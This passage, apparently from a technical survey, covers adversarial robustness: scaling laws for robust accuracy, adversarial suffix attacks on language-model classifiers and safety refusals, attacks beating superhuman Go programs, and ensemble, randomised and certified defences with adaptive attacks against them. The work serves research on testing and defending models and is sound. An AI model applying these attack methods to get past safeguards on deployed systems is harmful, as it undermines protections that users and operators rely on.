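Under standard training, larger networks were more accurate and withstood one-step attacks somewhat better, especially at small ε. This advantage is of little use against stronger attacks. *RobustBench*, the main public ranking of defences, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests networks with AutoAttack. A large CIFAR-10 network in the ranking, trained in the standard way, classifies 94.78% of unmodified images correctly and 0.00% under attack.

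After adversarial training with PGD at ε = 0.3, the smallest networks gave every digit the same label, although standard training made the same networks accurate. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. An accurate but fragile network can have a much higher loss under attack, so adversarial training may produce the useless network instead. The jump in robust accuracy that Bubeck and Sellke compared with their law comes after two doublings in network size. Below that size, robust accuracy is no better than it would be if the network always gave the same label.

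The loss on attacked examples kept falling as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard ResNet with one with layers up to ten times as wide, and the wider network again fitted the attacked examples better.

These results fit the idea that small networks can't represent a robust function, but they don't prove it, because training could also have failed to find one. The larger networks also needed more computation for each update, so the experiment did not separate the effect of size from the effect of training compute.

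### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) varied model size and the amount of training data separately. The team adversarially trained eight WideResNets, a common type of convolutional network, with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 to 100 million generated images, and the networks trained on almost every image only once. All runs used the TRADES loss and a ten-step PGD attack, so each update took about nine times as much compute as in standard training.

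Bartoldson and colleagues measured the quality of the generated images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and their seven image sources ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

They fitted this formula to the results:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F the FID. L is the TRADES loss on test images, which combines ordinary and robust performance. To convert it to robust accuracy, they used

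robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third depends only on image quality.

With images from the best source, increasing the network from 6 million to 316 million parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.10, which corresponds to a gain of about 7 percentage points in robust accuracy. Increasing the dataset from 5 million to 100 million images adds about 8 points. Doubling the network or dataset size shrinks the corresponding term in the loss formula by about 15%. The formula treats the two effects as independent, but the smallest networks gained less from large datasets than it predicts.

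The best network in the study had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million examples, drawn mostly from 300 million generated images. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. The formula predicts about 74% robust accuracy for this network and only about 78% for an infinitely large network trained on the same number of examples.

Size can be a disadvantage when training compute is fixed, because a larger network can process fewer examples. An earlier record holder with 267 million parameters reached 70.69% robust accuracy. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on about 3.4 times as many examples and reached 71.59%. According to the formula, training with 100 times as much compute should use about 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many images.

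### The predicted ceiling and human performance

With an infinitely large network and unlimited perfect images, the first two terms vanish and L is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With images from the best source, the limit is about 84%. A second formula fitted to the same experiments has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the limit for perfect images to about 87%.

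The exact ceiling is therefore uncertain, and it lies far beyond anything the experiments tested. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 700 million times as many as their best network needed. It is more certain that, with current methods, making everything bigger takes a great deal of computation to gain a few more points.

They also looked into why accuracy might level off below 100%. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label the altered versions of those images. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, roughly a quarter lower than on the originals. Assuming people would label all the other 7,371 altered images correctly, average human accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

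Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the altered images as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The match between the predicted ceiling and the human figure could be partly a coincidence. The 90.46% figure does not measure human robustness, because the attack was aimed at the network, not at people. It might also be lower for images that fool a more robust network, since earlier work cited in the paper found that attacks on such networks mislead people more often. The figure also comes from only three colleagues, which is a very small sample.

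The invalid images complicate Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier. The finding still holds if every altered image keeps the label of the original photograph. But if some allowed changes turn a horse into what people see as a dog, a classifier that agrees with people cannot have perfect robust accuracy on this benchmark.

### Size and data in the benchmark tables

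The network with 73.71% robust accuracy leads the CIFAR-10 table of Croce and colleagues at ε = 8/255. Swin-L, the large version of an image transformer, leads on ImageNet at the usual radius of 4/255, with 59.68% robust and 78.62% ordinary accuracy. The newest entries in these tables are from 2024, so later networks may have done better.

Results from the same paper show the effect of size more clearly than a comparison of the leaders with older networks, which would mix in the effects of data and training method. The table shows robust CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks from two papers led by Sven Gowal. The first two columns of results come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, and the third from a 2021 paper on generated data.

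| Network | No extra images | Extra images | 100 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | not listed | not listed | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (about 37 million parameters) | not listed | 62.76% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (267 million parameters) | 57.14% | 65.87% | 66.10% |

Making the WideResNet about seven times as large added roughly 3 percentage points, while extra images added almost 9 points to the larger network. Even the small ResNet-18 with generated images beat the largest network without extra images. The gain from extra data may depend on network size, but the missing entries make this impossible to check.

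Larger networks are also more robust on ImageNet. One 2023 paper trained four sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, and their robust accuracies were 49.46%, 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70%, from the smallest model to the largest. Three sizes of another design, XCiT, reached 41.78%, 45.24% and 47.60%. The largest XCiT was less robust than the smallest ConvNeXt. The tables do not list training time or starting weights, so differences between these designs may come from training as well as architecture.

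### Language models with and without adversarial training

For language models, a perturbation is a change to the text instead of to pixel values. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested automated attacks that add a short string of text to the input, mainly on classification tasks such as detecting spam or telling whether a film review is positive. They measured the attack success rate, which is, of the inputs a model classified correctly, the share it got wrong once attacked.

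Pythia, one of the model families that Howe and colleagues tested, is well suited to isolating the effect of size. Its ten models learned from the same public text, and the researchers fine-tuned versions with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the same way. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

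Results for Qwen2.5, a newer family from Alibaba, were also mixed. Larger models were somewhat more robust on two of the four classification tasks, but not on spam, and showed no obvious gain on the fourth. But when chat versions of Qwen2.5 were tested on whether they refuse harmful requests, every increase in size improved robustness. Howe and colleagues think the difference is due to the safety training these versions had already received.

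Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round used more compute, so smaller models reached that level with less compute overall. This resembles the CIFAR-10 result, in which a smaller network was more robust for the same training budget. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it, but adversarial training did not widen it.

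Larger models were also more robust to a modest change in the attack. When the added text appeared near the end of the input instead of at the very end, they kept most of their robustness, while some small models improved little with more training. When the text appeared at the beginning, adversarial training did not reliably protect models of any size.

### The attacker's compute

A model can look robust to a fixed attack only because the attacker stopped too early. Howe and colleagues therefore also varied the attacker's compute and found that attack success rates rose smoothly with it, both before and after adversarial training. Larger models take more compute to attack because each attempt requires running the model.

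Dividing the attacker's compute by the model's pretraining compute allows a fair comparison between model sizes. On the spam task, attacks using 0.0001% of the pretraining compute succeeded about half the time against Pythia models. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, attacks using the same share of compute as before succeeded less than 10% of the time.

For every model size, however, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed to keep the same success rate. The attacker therefore gains if both sides keep doubling their compute on a model of fixed size. Increasing the model size shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This depends on the attack and on the trend continuing beyond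 the sizes they tested. Their results were less favourable to the defender for attacks not used in training.

Two studies of input changes not optimised to fool a model also found diminishing returns from size. *FLUKE* (2025) edited maths problems in eleven ways, such as changing the spelling or adding negation, and tested three Llama-3.1 models from Meta. The average loss of robustness was 10.4% with 8 billion parameters, 3.8% with 70 billion and 5.4% with 405 billion. Negation remained difficult at every size.

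*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) changed how the software splits text into the pieces a model reads. On multilingual maths problems, random changes to the splitting reduced performance by 21.09% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 16.21% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The two models performed almost identically without the changes, so the larger one was more robust but no better at the task. Across the study's tests, most of the improvement in robustness came between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Random changes are a weaker test than attacks, so neither study shows how these models would fare against an attacker.

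### Superhuman Go programs

Go shows the difference between general ability and robustness especially clearly, because the best programs play far better than any person. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) studied KataGo, the strongest open-source program. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games by exploiting the way it misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. People can learn to use this "cyclic" attack, and even novices can learn to defend against it.

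Tseng and colleagues did not vary the size of the network, so their results concern ability, training and architecture. They tested three defences, each against newly trained adversaries:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the cyclic attack to its training games.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board with attention.

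The first defence cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%, but training the adversary further raised it to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. After the nine rounds of the second defence, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but not the newest ones. In the table, search is the number of board positions the program examines before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary | KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate |
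|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New, non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |

The results in each row come from different amounts of search, so they can't be used to rank the defences. More search generally lowered the adversaries' win rates, but some attacks still worked at 65,536 positions per move. The separately trained adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of the compute used for the defended program.

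The vision transformer played at a professional level, but cyclic attacks beat it too, so the weakness does not require convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns mainly from games against itself. An opponent with the same blind spot rarely exposes it, so the program can become superhuman without learning to judge cyclic groups correctly. The researchers did not test this explanation by training a comparable program without self-play.

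## When can a combination be more robust than its members?

A combination can be more robust than its members only if they fail at different points in the perturbation set. If they fail at the same points, combining them doesn't improve robustness.

### Voting and random selection

A majority vote of three classifiers can be robust at an input x even if none of the three is. This happens when all three label x correctly and each errs somewhere in the perturbation set of x, but no two err at the same point. At least two are then right wherever the attacker moves x within that set, so the vote is right too.

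Now suppose two of the failure regions overlap. The attacker can move x into the overlap, where the two wrong members outvote the third. Picking one member at random for each input is safer than voting in this case, because the third member, which is correct, is still picked a third of the time.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, analyse such cases by recording which members each allowed change fools. For three members with equal weight, only the largest number that one change can fool matters:

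| Most members that one change can fool | Risk at x with random selection | Risk at x with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

A vote can even be less robust than every one of its members. Suppose three members vote on three equally likely inputs, and a different pair fails together on each input. Every member then has a robust risk of 2/3, while the vote has a robust risk of 1. But a vote fails only where at least half of its members do, so its robust risk is at most twice their average. Random selection has a stronger guarantee. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that its robust risk is never higher than that of its worst member.

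### Averaging scores

Most ensembles of neural networks average their members' scores instead of counting votes. If positive scores favor the correct class and three members output +1, +1 and −5, the majority vote is right, but the average is −1, which is wrong. With scores of −1, −1 and +5, only the average is right.

Averaging has no guarantee like the one for voting, because one confident member can outweigh all the others. Suppose each of ten models has a score of −10 on a different tenth of the inputs and +1 on the rest. Each model is wrong on only 10% of inputs, but the average score is −0.1 on every input, so the ensemble is always wrong.

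When the members have similar scores, averaging can make the ensemble less sensitive to changes in the input. Suppose M models are linear near x and have the same score s, with gradients g₁, …, g_M of equal length G. Let c be the cosine of the angle between any two gradients, so that their inner product is cG². The averaged score is still s, and the squared length of its gradient is

‖(g₁ + … + g_M)/M‖² = ( M·G² + M(M − 1)·cG² ) / M² = G² · (1 + (M − 1)c)/M

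Averaging therefore multiplies the gradient's length by √((1 + (M − 1)c)/M). The ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is s/G for a single model, and averaging increases it by the inverse of this factor.

| Cosine c | Gradient length with 12 models, relative to one | Distance to the boundary, relative to one | Gradient length with unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.36 | 0.71 |
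| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

When the cosine similarity between members' gradients is 0.5, twelve models already provide most of the possible gain in robustness. At 0.9, there is almost nothing to gain, however many models are combined.

Perpendicular gradients may not help against an ℓ∞ attacker. If each model uses a separate set of pixels, the gradients are perpendicular, but the attacker can change every pixel by the full ε at once. Each model's score then falls by as much as it would if the attacker targeted that model alone, and the average score falls by the mean of these drops.

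The same calculation shows why an attack on one member is a poor test of the whole ensemble. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proved that an ℓ2 attack on one linear model affects another in proportion to the cosine between their weights. With twelve models and c = 0, an attack on one member lowers the average score by 0.08 times the drop in that member's own score. An attack of the same length on the average lowers the average score by 0.29 times that drop, which makes it 3.5 times as effective.

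### Votes among equally accurate models

A Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best, typically 1% to 3% of accuracy. Hsu and colleagues proved a bound for a vote among k members of such a set, where k is odd. If an attack fools each member with probability at most p, p is below 1/2, and the members fail independently, the attack fools the vote with probability at most

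( 2√(p(1 − p)) )^k

This bound falls exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.3 and 101 members, it is 0.015%. The proof does not rely on the members having similar accuracy, so the result applies to any models that meet these conditions.

Independence is a strong requirement. Hsu and colleagues also proved a bound for members whose failures have a pairwise correlation of at most ρ. As k grows, this bound approaches

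p(1 − p)ρ / ( p(1 − p)ρ + (1/2 − p)² )

With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 34%, which is higher than the failure probability of a single member. Reducing the limit to 5% requires correlations of about 0.01. The limit is an upper bound, so the vote may fail much less often, but the theorem does not guarantee that. Low correlations are unlikely on natural data because a blurred or unusual photograph is harder for every model.

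Both theorems also assume a fixed rule that turns each input into its attacked version. But a white-box attacker examines the members and then chooses the change that fools most of them. Even if members fail independently under each particular change, a guarantee against every change has to add up the failure probabilities of all the changes the attacker could choose. An ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners. With p = 0.3, the sum of the bounds over the corners alone drops below 1 only with more than 24,000 members.

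The condition that p is below 1/2 matters just as much, because voting can make an ensemble of fragile networks more fragile than its members. An attack that fools each of eleven independent members 30% of the time fools their majority vote 7.8% of the time, but one that fools each member 60% of the time fools the vote 75% of the time.

Hsu and colleagues attacked the most accurate of a set of sparse decision trees and found that the trees whose predictions differed most from it usually kept the highest accuracy on the attacked data. This supports their proposal to switch to a different model after detecting an attack. It doesn't show that a vote among the trees would be robust, because a vote has to withstand an attack on all its members together, and the experiment measured how well an attack on one tree transfers to others. Releasing many diverse trees also made it easier to reconstruct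 the training data.

### Choosing a model at random

Random selection runs only one model per input, and the attacker does not know which one will be used. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied it as a game between a defender and an attacker in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. The attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each input changed or for the distance moved. If neither side randomizes, the game has no equilibrium, because whenever the defender trains a classifier against the current best attack, another attack becomes better.

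Pinot and colleagues then proved that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier h₁ in this game:

1. Find the best attack against h₁.
2. Find the classifier h₂ that does best on the attacked data.
3. Use h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise.

If λ is the weight of the attacker's penalty, between 0 and 1, the mixture is strictly better when α is larger than both λ and 1 − λ. In one illustration, an attacker can push eight points across the original boundary, and adversarial training reduces this to seven. With an equal mixture, six of the eight attacks work only half the time and the other two still always work. The mixture also allows three new attacks that work half the time, so an average of 6.5 attacks succeed.

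The guarantee covers few mixtures when the penalty on the attacker is small. With λ = 0.01, it applies only to those that use h₂ less than 1% of the time. The usual definition of robust risk includes no such penalty. The original theorem also considers only attackers who do not randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both attacker and defender randomise and proves that the game then always has approximate equilibria.

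Pinot and colleagues combined an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on attacks against the first. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the mixture had 55% accuracy under a version of PGD adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this attack was unsuitable because it follows the gradient of the members' average loss, which can lead to a point that fools none of them. Suppose two linear classifiers have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 and each has a score of 0.8 at x, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. Moving x directly towards one boundary fools that classifier, so random selection is wrong half the time. The average logistic loss is higher if x moves diagonally, equally towards both boundaries (0.65 compared with 0.58), but each score then falls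 by only 0.71 and both classifiers are still right. A perfect search for the highest average loss would therefore give a robust accuracy of 100% when the true figure is 50%. Averaging the two scores instead of choosing at random gives a classifier that is robust at this budget, because the diagonal is its weakest direction.

The replacement attack, ARC, takes the ensemble's members one at a time. For each, it estimates the shortest path across that member's decision boundary, adds a step in that direction, and keeps the step only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. On a mixture of two ResNet-20 networks built by Pinot and colleagues' method, ARC lowered measured robust accuracy from 61.10% to 40.71%. The first network alone scored 45.66% under ordinary PGD. Across five architectures, the mixtures were 3.2 to 6.1 percentage points less robust than their first members, and under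 ARC it was always best to use the first network alone.

### When random selection helps

In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when mixing two models reduces robust risk. Let r₁ and r₂ be the models' robust risks, and let q be the probability of an input at which an attacker can fool either model but never both with the same change. Random selection improves on the better model if and only if

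q > |r₁ − r₂|

When this holds, the best mixture chooses each model half the time, and its robust risk is (r₁ + r₂ − q)/2. If the two models have robust risks of 0.5 and 0.6 and q = 0.2, the mixture has a robust risk of 0.45.

This explains why Pinot and colleagues' mixtures failed. The second network has no robustness, so its risk is 100%. If the first has a risk of 54.34%, as the ResNet-20 did, q must be above 45.66%. The changes that fool the first network would then have to fail against the second on about 84% of the images where an attacker can fool the first, and adversarial inputs transfer too easily for that.

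For M models with risks sorted from r₁ (the lowest) to r_M, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that no choice of weights can bring the risk of random selection below the smallest of r₁/1, r₂/2, …, r_M/M. Random selection among five models with a risk of 0.5 each could at best reach a risk of 0.1, and only if no single change to an input fools two of them.

### Replacing randomness with a fixed rule

With only two classes, + and −, some deterministic rule always does at least as well as random selection against an attacker who faces no penalty for attacking. Suppose a rule returns + whenever the share of members that predict + exceeds a threshold t.

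1. Take an input whose correct label is +, and let the attacker reduce the share of members that say + to its lowest value, s. Random selection is then wrong with probability 1 − s.
2. The threshold rule fails if t is at least s. For a t drawn evenly between 0 and 1, this also has probability 1 − s.
3. The same argument works for inputs labelled −. The robust risk of random selection is therefore the average risk of all the threshold rules, and at least one of them is no worse than average.

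Majority vote is not always the best rule. In the earlier example with three inputs, where a different pair of members fails at each input, suppose that two inputs have the label + and one has the label −. The majority vote then has a risk of 1. Returning + only when all members return + has a risk of 2/3, and returning + when at least one member does has a risk of 1/3. The average of these three risks is 2/3, which is also the risk of selecting a member at random.

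This is consistent with the result of Pinot and colleagues, because they penalize the attacker for attacking. If a successful attack gains 1 and the penalty is 0.5, an attack that succeeds half the time has no net gain on average. A fixed rule fails either always or never at a given point, so a successful attack on it has a net gain of 0.5. Randomness can therefore discourage an attacker with limited resources even when it doesn't help against an unlimited one.

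The best fixed rule may lie outside the original model class, and applying it requires running every member. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a more general way to remove randomness, which is to fix several random draws in advance and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The number of draws must grow with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. With high probability, the vote's adversarial loss is then closely related to the random classifier's.

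### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also takes a vote, but among noisy copies of one input instead of among different models. Dbouk and Shanbhag credit work from 2019 by Mathias Lecuyer, Jeremy Cohen and others with a tight ℓ2 guarantee for this method. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the guarantee works as follows:

1. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy of x the label A, and suppose p is above 1/2.
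2. Let the attacker move x by δ. The noisy copies of the old and new inputs come from overlapping Gaussian clouds, so the probability of label A can fall only gradually.
3. The fall is largest if the region labelled A has a flat edge perpendicular to δ. This edge is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, where Φ is the normal distribution function. After the move, the probability of A is Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).
4. This is still above 1/2 if ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

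R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, slightly more than the usual ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10. The noise added to a CIFAR-10 image is far larger, with a typical ℓ2 norm of about 28.

Smoothing doesn't require the copies to fail independently under attack, because the overlap between the clouds limits how fast the vote can change. But the classifier has to recognise very noisy images. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but usually lowers p.

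Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method samples noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence bound on p. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the bound is only 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a certified radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 1.91.

### Certified ensembles

If each member of an ensemble has a certificate, their majority vote has one too. Suppose three correct members have certified radii of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 at some input. For any change smaller than 0.5, at least two members stay correct, so the vote is certified up to 0.5. This radius is never larger than the largest member's radius at that input, though the member with the largest radius can differ from one input to the next.

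Smoothing the whole ensemble can do better, because averaging makes predictions on noisy copies more stable. Suppose the gap between the scores for the correct class and its main rival varies with the noise and is roughly normally distributed. If M models have gaps with the same mean and spread and pairwise correlation c, averaging them multiplies the spread by √((1 + (M − 1)c)/M), the same factor as in the gradient calculation, and divides the certified radius by that factor. A single model with p = 0.8 at σ = 0.5 has a radius of 0.42. Averaging twelve such models with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 raises p to 0.87 and the radius to 0.57.

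Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) smooth an ensemble in this way in *CEAR*. They train each network with a different noise level, drawn from 50% below to 50% above a base value, to make the members less alike. The training labels are probabilities predicted by another network, which are meant to give smoother decision boundaries. One version weights each member in proportion to its certified accuracy on separate validation images, so members with certified accuracies of 60%, 50% and 40% would have weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27.

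To certify an input, the method finds the ensemble's most frequent label over a set of noisy copies. It then draws new copies and computes a lower bound on how often the ensemble gives that label. If the bound is above 1/2, the method returns a radius. Otherwise, it gives no answer. Sadig and colleagues report higher average certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

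They also add noise at prediction time to obscure gradients, which can make an attack fail but does not affect a certificate. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since every member must process every noisy copy. An ensemble of five needs 500,000 network evaluations to certify one image with 100,000 copies.

### Boosting for robustness

The improper learner of Montasser and colleagues builds its vote by boosting, adding members that correct the errors of earlier ones. Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed a practical version for random selection, called BARRE:

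1. Train the first network by ordinary adversarial training.
2. Start the next network from the weights of the previous one.
3. Attack the whole random ensemble, including the new network, and train the new network on the results.
4. Adjust the selection probabilities at intervals to minimise the ensemble's robust risk on the training data. The risk is a convex function of these probabilities, so the search has no false minima.

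Step 3 includes the new network in the attack, which keeps that network from becoming as fragile as the second network in Pinot and colleagues' mixtures. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under ARC, with random selection among four networks for ResNet-18 and five for the other types.

| Network | One adversarially trained model | Independently trained members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
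| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

Boosting improves on independent training by only 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Most of the improvement comes from combining several robust networks whose weaknesses differ slightly because they started from different random weights. The gains are also small compared with the theoretical limit. If five ResNet-20 networks each have the same risk as the first, the lower bound on robust risk is 11.6%, but BARRE's measured risk is 52.65%, so the members evidently still fail on mostly the same inputs.

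MRBoost, a 2022 method, instead applies boosting to ensembles that average their members' scores. With four members, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 0.1 percentage points of BARRE's for all three architectures, but MRBoost needed four times as much computation per prediction as BARRE. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a larger, adversarially trained single network can match MRBoost in both robustness and computation. BARRE avoids the extra computation but still has to store every member.

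An ensemble trained by boosting for averaging may not work well when one member is selected at random. When Dbouk and Shanbhag selected randomly among five MobileNetV1 networks trained with MRBoost, the best selection probability for the last network was zero. That network had been trained to correct the others' combined score and was not robust enough to be used alone.

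## Do real ensembles hold up under attack?

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether averaging over many models makes adversarial inputs harmless. They trained twelve networks on MNIST, each with a different random seed for its starting weights, training batches and dropout. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the digits when FGSM with ε = 0.25 targeted the whole ensemble, and still misclassified 87.9% when the attack targeted only one member.

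A single network of the same type misclassified 89.4% of digits under FGSM with the same ε, so averaging gave no visible protection. The small gap between 91.1% and 87.9% suggests that the members shared most of their weaknesses. If their gradients had been perpendicular, an attack on one member would have lowered the average score only a twelfth as much as it lowered that member's own score. FGSM takes a single step, so a stronger attack on the ensemble could only have raised the 91.1% error rate.

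### How often models make the same mistake

Goodfellow and colleagues also measured how often mistakes transfer between very different models. They made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave the ones that fooled it to two simpler models, a softmax classifier (a linear model for several classes) and an RBF network with no hidden layers.

| Share of digits with the same wrong label as the deep network | Softmax classifier | RBF network |
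|---|---|---|
| Among all digits that fooled the deep network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Among digits that both models got wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

The softmax classifier got about 65% of these digits wrong and the RBF network about 29% (the first row divided by the second). When the softmax classifier erred, it nearly always chose the same wrong label as the deep network. Choosing at random among the nine wrong labels would match only 11% of the time.

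Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task. A perturbation then transfers if it is large enough and points roughly along the other model's loss gradient, as many directions do. They say this explains a significant part of transferability but not all of it. The later proof that one perturbation can flip a network's prediction on every training point, whatever its width or starting weights, supports the same idea in a special case.

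Attacks can transfer much better in one direction than in the other. Attacks made on a standard network fooled an adversarially trained one on 19.6% of digits, while attacks made on the adversarially trained network fooled the standard one on 40.9%. Attacking the adversarially trained network directly with FGSM produced a slightly lower error rate, 17.9%, than the transferred attack did. That is a warning sign of gradient masking, so the direct attack probably understated this network's weakness.

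Attackers use ensembles too. To fool a model they cannot inspect, they often look for one change to the input that fools several models of their own, because such a change is more likely to transfer to the target.

### Combining weak defences

Combining different kinds of defence might work better than combining similar networks. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested three such combinations. They used adaptive attacks to search for the smallest ℓ2 change that would fool each one, so a stronger defence should require a larger change.

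The first combination, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a smoothed copy. If the predicted probabilities differ too much, it rejects the image as adversarial. Reducing the colour levels should remove small changes to many pixels, while smoothing should remove large changes to a few. Its inventors had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on a half-and-half mix of ordinary and adversarial images, but the attacks in their test ignored the defence. The attacks by He and colleagues succeeded on every image, with these average changes:

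| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, with rejection | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, beating the combination required a change 23% larger than beating its stronger part, colour reduction. On CIFAR-10, the combination seemed weaker than colour reduction alone, but this is probably an artefact of the attack. An image needs similar predictions on all three copies to avoid rejection, so a change that beats the combination should usually beat colour reduction too. The 0.945 therefore probably means that the attack on colour reduction missed smaller changes, which is plausible because rounding colours removes the gradient.

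The second combination used 21 classifiers on MNIST. One general classifier chose among all ten digits, and 20 specialists chose among subsets based on which digits attacks tend to confuse. The combination was meant to stop any attack from fooling the general classifier and all the relevant specialists at once with high confidence. He et al. attacked it by minimising the sum of the relevant classifiers' losses. The average size of a successful change was 3.87, compared with 3.65 for a single general classifier, so the 20 extra networks made the attack only 6% harder by this measure.

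The third combination consisted of three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10, which rejected an image if any of them flagged it. To attack all three, He and colleagues built a new classifier with an additional class, "adversarial":

1. Each detector gives a score that is positive when it flags the image. Take the highest of the three scores, D.
2. Set the score of the "adversarial" class to D + 1 times the highest ordinary class score. If any detector flags the image, the "adversarial" class then wins.
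3. Run a standard attack on this classifier, aiming for an ordinary but wrong class. If it succeeds, it has fooled the original classifier and all three detectors.

The average change rose from 0.11 with no detectors to 0.18 with all three, which is still imperceptible. He et al. suspected that attacks on one detector might also fool the others, so they attacked each detector separately and tested the results on the other two. Attacks on the two stronger detectors fooled the weakest one at least 92% of the time, but transferred between the two stronger detectors only 43% of the time in one direction and 51% in the other. A small change could still fool both when the attack targeted them together, so moderate transfer rates are not good evidence that a combination is robust.

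### Training members to fail differently

Several methods add a term to the training loss so that ensemble members make different mistakes. The methods differ mainly in which property of the members they try to vary.

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which Tianyu Pang and others introduced in 2019, works with the probabilities that members give to the wrong classes. For each member, it puts these probabilities into a vector and scales it to length 1. If M is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, training minimises the members' usual losses minus

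α · (entropy of the average prediction) + β · log det( MᵀM )

The determinant is 0 if two members divide probability among the wrong classes in exactly the same proportions, and 1 if all the vectors are perpendicular. With two members, it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their vectors. ADP lets members agree on the right answer but encourages them to disagree about the wrong classes. It does not directly control how predictions change when the input changes, so members with different second choices may still be fooled by the same adversarial perturbation.

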